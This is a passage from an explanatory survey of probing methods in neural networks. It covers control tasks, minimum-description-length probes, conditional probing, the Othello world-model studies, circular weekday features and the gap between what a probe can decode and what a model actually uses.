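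A feature can pass the test for extractability even when selectivity is low. A linear probe that identifies the part of speech by recognising words still uses a weighted sum, and a unit in the next layer could use the same weights. The problem is that almost any other labelling of the words would be extractable too. A similar problem arises when a linear decoder can classify category from neurons that code shape.

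One limit of the control task is that accuracy on its random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the probe has to identify the word before it can recall the tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the experimenters replaced a trained model with a random one. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit features of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. A memorised label helps only if the same item appears again in the test, and whole sentences rarely do.

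### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose scoring a probe by how much it helps to compress the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident and accurate probe makes the message short. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

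One way to count it is the *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights before the labels. Weights that need little precision are cheap to send, so a simple probe costs less than a complicated one. The other way is the *online code*, in which Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the first block has t₁ labels and there are K possible tags, the total length is

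L = t₁ · log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(label | activations)

where the sum covers all the later labels, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which Alice sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels using the activations of one of two layers:

| Labels | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
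| 201–400 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 180 | 430 |

Probes on the two layers might be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels. The code is still much shorter for layer A because its probe needs fewer examples to learn the pattern.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using probes with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). This suggests that the layer encodes random tags better than parts of speech, but the variational code was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267), which is more sensible. On the next layer the gap was much larger, at 85 and 470 kilobits. The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. On that next ELMo layer, the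 probe's two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Accuracy also depended more on the details of the probe than code length did. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the word-embedding layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Description length fits the graded reading of explicitness well, because it accounts for both how well a probe performs and how hard it is to obtain. It still requires choosing a decoder class, since Alice and Bob have to agree on what kind of probe to train. It also differs from the formal criterion, because a feature that some linear readout extracts perfectly could still have a long code if finding the weights takes a lot of data.

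### Is the most accurate probe always the best?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole idea of restraining the probe. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information the activations r carry about a feature F. For any probe q,

I(F; r) ≥ H(F) − H_q(F | r)

As before, H(F) is the initial uncertainty about the feature, and H_q(F | r) is the probe's average loss in bits. The right-hand side can never exceed the true information, so a more accurate probe always gives a better estimate, however complicated the probe is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds structure in the activations and one that learns the task.

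They also object to penalising memorisation. People learn much of a language by memorising it word by word, and a measure that favours probes that memorise poorly might not capture this. The best solution to the control task is also a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so the task doesn't look much like natural language.

The mathematics is right, but it concerns how much information the activations contain, not the format of that information. Pimentel and colleagues show this themselves by assuming that BERT, a language model from 2018, never gives two different sentences identical activations. The activations then determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. With perfect probes, every layer that gives different sentences different activations would get the same score as the raw text. *Conditional probing*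 (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a code that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary number. This code contains as much information as BERT's activations but is much less useful.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network might make grammar easier to extract. They say that nobody had defined ease of extraction rigorously, except possibly in the theory behind V-information, which they recommend for future work. Their own results show why the idea is hard to avoid. They trained powerful probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT or fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations identify the word as well as its context, so they must carry at least as much information as fastText's. But in Basque, the uncertainty left after probing was higher with BERT (0.36 bits) than with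 fastText (0.29 bits). This result was misleading because the probes had limited data and the tags were harder to learn from BERT's format.

The best available probe is the right tool for finding any trace of a feature in a layer, but testing whether the layer represents the feature explicitly requires a limited probe.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a network has three layers, each receiving input only from the one before, and that we want to know where it explicitly represents the difference between chairs and cars. We have many pictures of 100 chairs and 100 cars, and we decide in advance that 90% counts as high accuracy. The test pictures show the same 200 objects in new positions and on new backgrounds. For the control task, we toss a coin to label each object "chair" or "car", and it keeps that label in every picture. Linear probes give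 these results:

| Signals | Trained network | Random weights | Control task, trained network | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 60% | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Layer 1 | 71% | 67% | 58% | 13 |
| Layer 2 | 94% | 70% | 63% | 31 |
| Layer 3 | 94% | 69% | 61% | 33 |

The difference is easier to read from layer 1 than from the pixels, by 11 points of accuracy, but a random layer provides 7 of those points and the accuracy is still well below 90%. Layer 2 reaches 94%, 23 points above layer 1. Random weights improve by only 3 points at the same step, so training accounts for most of the gain. The control score of 63% shows that a probe on layer 2 can't easily memorize a label for each object. Layer 2 therefore meets both conditions and represents the difference explicitly. The difference is just as easy to extract from layer 3, but layer 3 adds nothing to what layer 2 already provides.

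If the control score for layer 2 had been 92%, we would suspect that the probe had memorised labels for individual objects. We could check by testing it on chairs and cars that never appeared in training. If a large nonlinear probe scored 95% on the pixels, our conclusion about layer 2 would not change, because that score would only confirm that the pixels contain the information.

### What changes when we can record everything

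An experimenter can record every unit in a network and repeat the recording exactly, because the same input normally produces the same activations. This largely removes the ambiguity that Kriegeskorte and Douglas find in brain recordings, although a probe can still fail if it was trained on too few examples.

A network's wiring is also known, because the program specifies every input to each layer. We can therefore compare a layer with its complete input, which the test for distinctness requires. In the primate brain, about a third of the possible connections between pairs of visual areas exist, so it is hard to list everything that an area receives.

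Having access to every unit makes it easier to fit noise. If a layer has 4,000 units and we train a linear probe on 1,000 pictures, the probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out pictures is informative.

### Copies in later layers

Many modern networks have *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. If x is the input and r(x) is what the layer computes from it, the layer passes on

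x′ = x + r(x)

A linear probe with weights w that worked on x gives the following sum when we apply it to x′:

w · x′ = w · x + w · r(x)

If the layer's own contribution hardly affects this sum, the old probe still works. A feature that became easy to read at layer 5 can remain easy to read at layer 20, even if no layer in between did anything with it. Layer 20 is then in the same position as MT for the direction of simple motion.

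Subtracting the earlier layer's score from the later one's can also hide information that the later layer has added. Suppose that words are equally often nouns and verbs, and that 90% of them can only be one or the other. A probe on the input gets these right and guesses the rest, so it scores 95%. Suppose also that a later layer has lost the tags of the unambiguous words but has computed the others from context. A probe on this layer gets the ambiguous 10% right and guesses the rest, so it scores 55%. Subtraction makes the layer 40 points worse than the input, even though it has added the tags of the ambiguous words.

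Hewitt and colleagues solve this problem with *conditional probing*. They train one probe on the input and the layer together, train another on the input alone, and take the difference:

gain = performance(input and layer) − performance(input alone)

In the example, the gain is 5 points, because the layer and the input together allow a score of 100%. A layer that exactly copies the input gives a gain of zero. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, they found that the part-of-speech information that seemed lost in later layers was only information already available from the input. Conditional probing doesn't replace the test for extractability, because the layer in the example has a positive gain but is useless by itself for most words.

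Language models raise a further problem because they have a separate list of activations for each word or piece of a word. "Love" is a noun in "the love of money" and a verb in "they love money". A probe on the input for "love" alone can't distinguish the two uses. A probe on a later layer might succeed just because the network has copied a signal from "the" or "they" into the activations for "love". The network would then have collected signals in one place without changing their format, like the area that received copies of both spots. A strict test would compare a probe on the later layer with a probe on the inputs for all the words in the sentence.

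*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which a signal has to travel from one sentence to the end of the prompt. The researchers add the signal to one of nine sentences at layer 0, then train a linear probe to identify that sentence from the layer 24 activations at the end of the prompt. If the probe succeeds, the signal has reached the end of the prompt in a readable form. To show that the network made it more readable, they would also have to probe all nine sentences at layer 0.

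### Current practice

Researchers still use linear probes and random labels in 2025 and 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how networks work internally, presents control tasks and selectivity much as Hewitt and Liang defined them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies their method to new languages by giving each distinct word a random part of speech. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes that Voita and Titov used.

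Some newer controls use random labels differently. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that track a changing state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. The control swaps the complete lists of labels between sequences. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored almost 100%. The real probes are therefore unlikely to have relied on something like position in the sequence. But if the test sequences are new, even a probe that had memorised all its training labels should score at chance on random labels. This makes the control a weaker test of memorisation than Hewitt and Liang's, in which words from the training data appear again in the test.

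*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random probes instead of random labels. The feature is whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. For each layer of six models, the researchers replaced the trained probe's weights with random ones, and performance was near chance. So a random direction in the activations does not reliably separate the two kinds of prompt. This is a weak control because it doesn't rule out that the trained probe detects some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their style.

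Reporting only the best layer can be misleading, because with dozens of layers, one may score well by luck. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) therefore also reports results for layers chosen in advance, along with checks using random labels and a version of the model without instruction training.

Probing is now often only one stage of a study. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes, ran two adapted control tasks and tested the probes on tasks they had not been trained on. They then altered the models' activations to see whether the answers changed. They based these alterations on differences between average activations rather than on the probes' weights, because a linear probe may give a large weight to a unit just to cancel noise in another.

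## What has probing found in artificial neural networks?

Linear probes can read many features from current vision and language models, including some that nobody trained the models to output. Fewer studies show that a particular layer made a feature easier to read or that the model uses it.

### Depth, position and category in vision networks

Many current vision networks are transformers, which cut an image into square patches and keep a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, called the class token, summarizes the whole image.

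*From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes probes that predict depth, the distance from the camera, in indoor photographs. In a trained transformer, the linear probe's error was lowest at layers 5 to 8 and higher again at layer 12, the last. In a network with random weights, the error was about the same at every layer. The probe could still partly predict depth from the random network, because tokens carry information about their position and the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer things than the top. Training reduced the error by 23% relative to the random network. A nonlinear probe with 257 times as many parameters did worse on the test photographs, so there is no sign that reading out depth requires more than a linear probe.

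An object's pose also becomes easier to decode. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) scores how well pose can be decoded, with 1 for perfect decoding and about 0 for none. For simple grey shapes, the score in DINOv2 rose from 0.60 at the first processing step to 0.91 at layer 2. For photographs showing the whole object, it was between 0.95 and 0.99 at the output of four widely used networks (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE). These networks retain pose on the way to recognising objects, which agrees with what Hong's team found for position and size.

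The result depends on which tokens the probe can use. In the same study, the class token and the average of all the patch tokens scored between −0.05 and 0.05, so pose was practically unreadable from them. In contrast, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that a linear readout of the class token in DINOv3, a later network, explained 88% of the variance in 12 position variables on average. It used two sets of 10,000 generated scenes. The networks and images differ, so it is hard to tell what causes the disagreement, but it does show that "the last layer represents position" is too vague a claim to test.

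Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, sampled 250 units from each convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and calculated how much information each unit's activation carried about the part of the photograph it responded to. Information about contrast peaked at the third convolutional layer and information about orientation at the fifth. Both then fell below their levels in an untrained network. Information about object identity rose sharply only in the late layers, both in single units and in whole populations.

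A weighted sum over many units might still recover orientation, as it can position in IT, so the fall in orientation information doesn't show that orientation becomes implicit.

### The Othello studies

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million random games, each written only as a list of moves. They didn't give the model the rules or a picture of the board, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was only 0.02% when they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the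 result.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did very well. They concluded that the model's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe was now almost perfect. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

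| Probe | Labels | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 74.6% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 37% |

The 37% is a weak baseline, because always guessing the most common state of each square would be right 62% of the time. But the gap between the two linear probes on the trained model doesn't depend on the 37% baseline.

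The exclusive-or example explains why the labels matter so much. A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | black |
| Black | opponent | white |
| White | player to move | white |
| White | opponent | black |

Changing either the player to move or the owner changes the colour, so colour is the exclusive-or of the two. A model could make both easy to read while a linear probe still couldn't read colour. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues found about 75% accuracy for the linear black-and-white probe at most layers.

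So colour is implicit in this model and ownership is explicit. Li and colleagues had measured colour correctly, but their result didn't justify a conclusion about the whole board. A linear probe may fail because the experimenter chose a different feature from the one the network makes easy to read. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious choice, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

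But if experimenters can keep changing the labels until a linear probe works, they will find that almost any network represents something explicitly. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance. Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance, which is a reason to prefer the second description. Experimenters therefore need a reason for their labels that doesn't come from the probe, such as the rules of the game or the effect of changing the activations.

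Both teams also changed the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the nonlinear probe reported a board with one disc flipped, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. It fell to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got about the same result just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations:

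h′ = h + αw

Here h is the list of activations, w is the direction and α sets the size of the change. The model averaged 0.10 errors with the change and 2.72 without it. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc even more reliably, with 0.02 errors. The model therefore seems to use this representation of the board to predict moves. It may also have another way to predict them, since late in the game the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can.

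Later work suggests that the finding extends to other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the new labels and success even in a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

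### Do features lie along straight lines?

The Othello results fit the *linear representation hypothesis*. As Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the hypothesis has historically been that every feature lies along a single line in the space of activations, and that a model's state is the sum of a small number of such features.

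A successful linear probe shows that some weighted sum of activations predicts the feature. This is not enough to establish that the network represents the feature linearly, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* warns. The linear representation hypothesis also specifies how the activations change when the feature does, and many different changes are compatible with the same weighted sum.

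Engels and colleagues found features that need more than one dimension to represent. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. By grouping similar directions, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They call such a feature irreducible because no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or that never occur together. By contrast, a place's latitude and longitude could be two separate features.

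A circle contradicts the first claim of the hypothesis, but a linear readout can still extract a lot from it. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a readout points halfway between Saturday and Sunday. It gives 0.90 for both of those days, 0.22 for Friday and Monday, and a negative number for the rest, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the weekend. But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because Tuesday and Thursday lie between them on the circle. If the model had only these two dimensions, it would represent "weekend" explicitly but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday".

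To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activations at that word to their average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a readable code doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

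Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, does the arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied the relevant activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the sum itself, not wrapped past 12, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and it never answered with a month. Even when the model got the original question wrong, it had often computed the right sum. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because the model can use the circle to identify August without using it to add six months.

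The sums also have circular codes, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. A circle with a period of 10 puts 4 and 14 in the same place, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. These codes are further evidence against the one-line-per-feature claim.

Researchers have also tested whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activations towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted them towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

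Gupta and colleagues also moved the activations halfway to the next day before the model predicted what time a train would leave. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change in a direction outside the circle moved it by 1 to 2 hours. So although the position between days varies systematically with the time of day, the model doesn't seem to use it to predict the hour. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring. They tested only weekdays, which really are discrete, so the result could differ for continuous features such as colour.

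### Explicit features with little variance

Most of the circles above came from methods that look for the largest patterns in the activations. These methods can miss a feature even if it is perfectly readable.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is exclusive-or extended to four inputs. The networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs, and the last step for each was a linear readout of the same layer. By the test for extractability, both features were therefore equally explicit in that layer.

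Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that differed in the easy feature, but the hard feature was not visible.

Two units are enough to show how this can happen. Let e and h be the easy and hard features, each equal to +1 or −1, and suppose that the units respond with

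r₁ = 3e + h and r₂ = 3e − h

As in the factorised code for objects and positions, the sum and the difference recover both features without error. But e accounts for 90% of the variance and h for 10%. Noise in the recordings would also obscure h before e.

In this experiment, looking at variance draws attention to the easy feature, which was already explicit in the input and which the network only had to copy. To know what the network computed, we need to look at the hard feature, which became explicit inside the network.

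The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in different ways. One network might compute an exclusive-or by detecting "either but not both", and another by detecting "only the left" and "only the right", so the same feature can be spread over different patterns in different networks. This also makes comparisons by overall similarity unreliable. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, although only the first could compute the hard feature.

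### Which results test distinctness?

A linear probe on one layer tests only extractability. The DINOv3 result adds a comparison with random weights, which shows that training made position easier to read out but doesn't show which layer was responsible. The studies of depth, pose and the Othello board compare successive layers, so they provide evidence about distinctness. Those comparisons are incomplete if the probe reads one token but the next layer receives input from many.

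In the Othello model, a probe at the most recent move could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step, which copies information between tokens, and 98.9% afterwards. The attention step had only brought together signals that were spread across the list of moves. A square is occupied if its name appears anywhere in that list or if it is one of the four that start with a disc, and Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the whole list. Whose disc is on a square is a better candidate for a feature that the model makes explicit, because it depends on all the flips so far. However, the baseline in both studies was a random network, not a linear readout of every move.

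The month experiments come closest to a full test. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues compared activations immediately before and after a step that processes each token separately, so the activations before it were its complete input. Before the step, they could swap the starting month by changing the activations along a small set of directions, and the answer changed as predicted over 95% of the time. After the step, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer now worked almost every time. Although they used interventions instead of probe accuracy, their results likewise show that the answer became available in a simple form at that step.

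### Readable features that a network doesn't use

Experimenters can also test use by removing what a probe reads. To remove a single direction w, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

After this, w · h′ is zero for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. If the model still behaves the same way, it probably didn't need that direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this approach to Elazar and co-workers, who found in 2021 that how accurately a probe reads out a feature need not match how important the feature is for the task.

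Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, went a step further by dividing a probe's direction into smaller features. The probe reads whether a statement is true from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that the probe weighted most, and separately found the features to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only 2 of the top 16 were on both lists. They then removed equal numbers of features from different groups and counted how many answers changed:

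| Features removed | Answers changed | Answers changed, separate test data |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13–27% | 12.2% |
| Only on the probe's list | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

Removing features that were only on the probe's list had the largest effect on the probe's output, even though it changed fewer of the model's answers. This was partly expected because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also much smaller on separate data. Still, a large weight in an accurate probe was a poor guide to what the model relied on. The experiment covers a single layer, so it does not test distinctness.

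A model may also fail to reflect in its output a feature that a probe can read. *Causal Tongue-Tie* compares a linear probe with the model's yes-or-no answer in the same run. The probe can distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A" using the model's activations, even when the model's answers don't distinguish them.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten objects. They compared linear probes with activation patching, which means copying a token's activations from one image's run into another's and seeing whether the answer changes:

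| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | middle | poorly | yes |
| Object patch | final | over 90% | no |
| Class token | middle | about 90% | no |
| Class token | final | yes | yes |

The order of processing can explain why some tokens carry the count without affecting the output. In the middle layers, the class token already carries the count, but later layers still add signals from the patches, which may override any value the experimenter copied in. By the final layers, the class token has received the information from the patches, so changing an object patch no longer affects the output. The count in those patches resembles the direction signal in deCharms and Zador's MT neuron without an axon, because it is present but not passed on.

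The object patches in the middle layers are more surprising, because they influence the answer even though a linear probe can hardly decode the count from them. But the two tests differed, since the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while patching could succeed by moving the answer from one object to two. The data set was also small, with about 750 training images for tokens of 768 activations each, so the probes may have missed a signal that more data would have revealed.

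Even two equally accurate readouts can suggest different conclusions about how a network uses information. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two linear models that predicted activity in a face-selective area of the human brain from the same layer of AlexNet. One allowed positive and negative weights, and the other favoured a small number of positive weights. The two models predicted activity for new images about equally well. For each model, the researchers then switched off the 1% of AlexNet's units it weighted most and measured which of 1,000 categories AlexNet became worse at recognising. The two patterns of impairment correlated at only 0.149.
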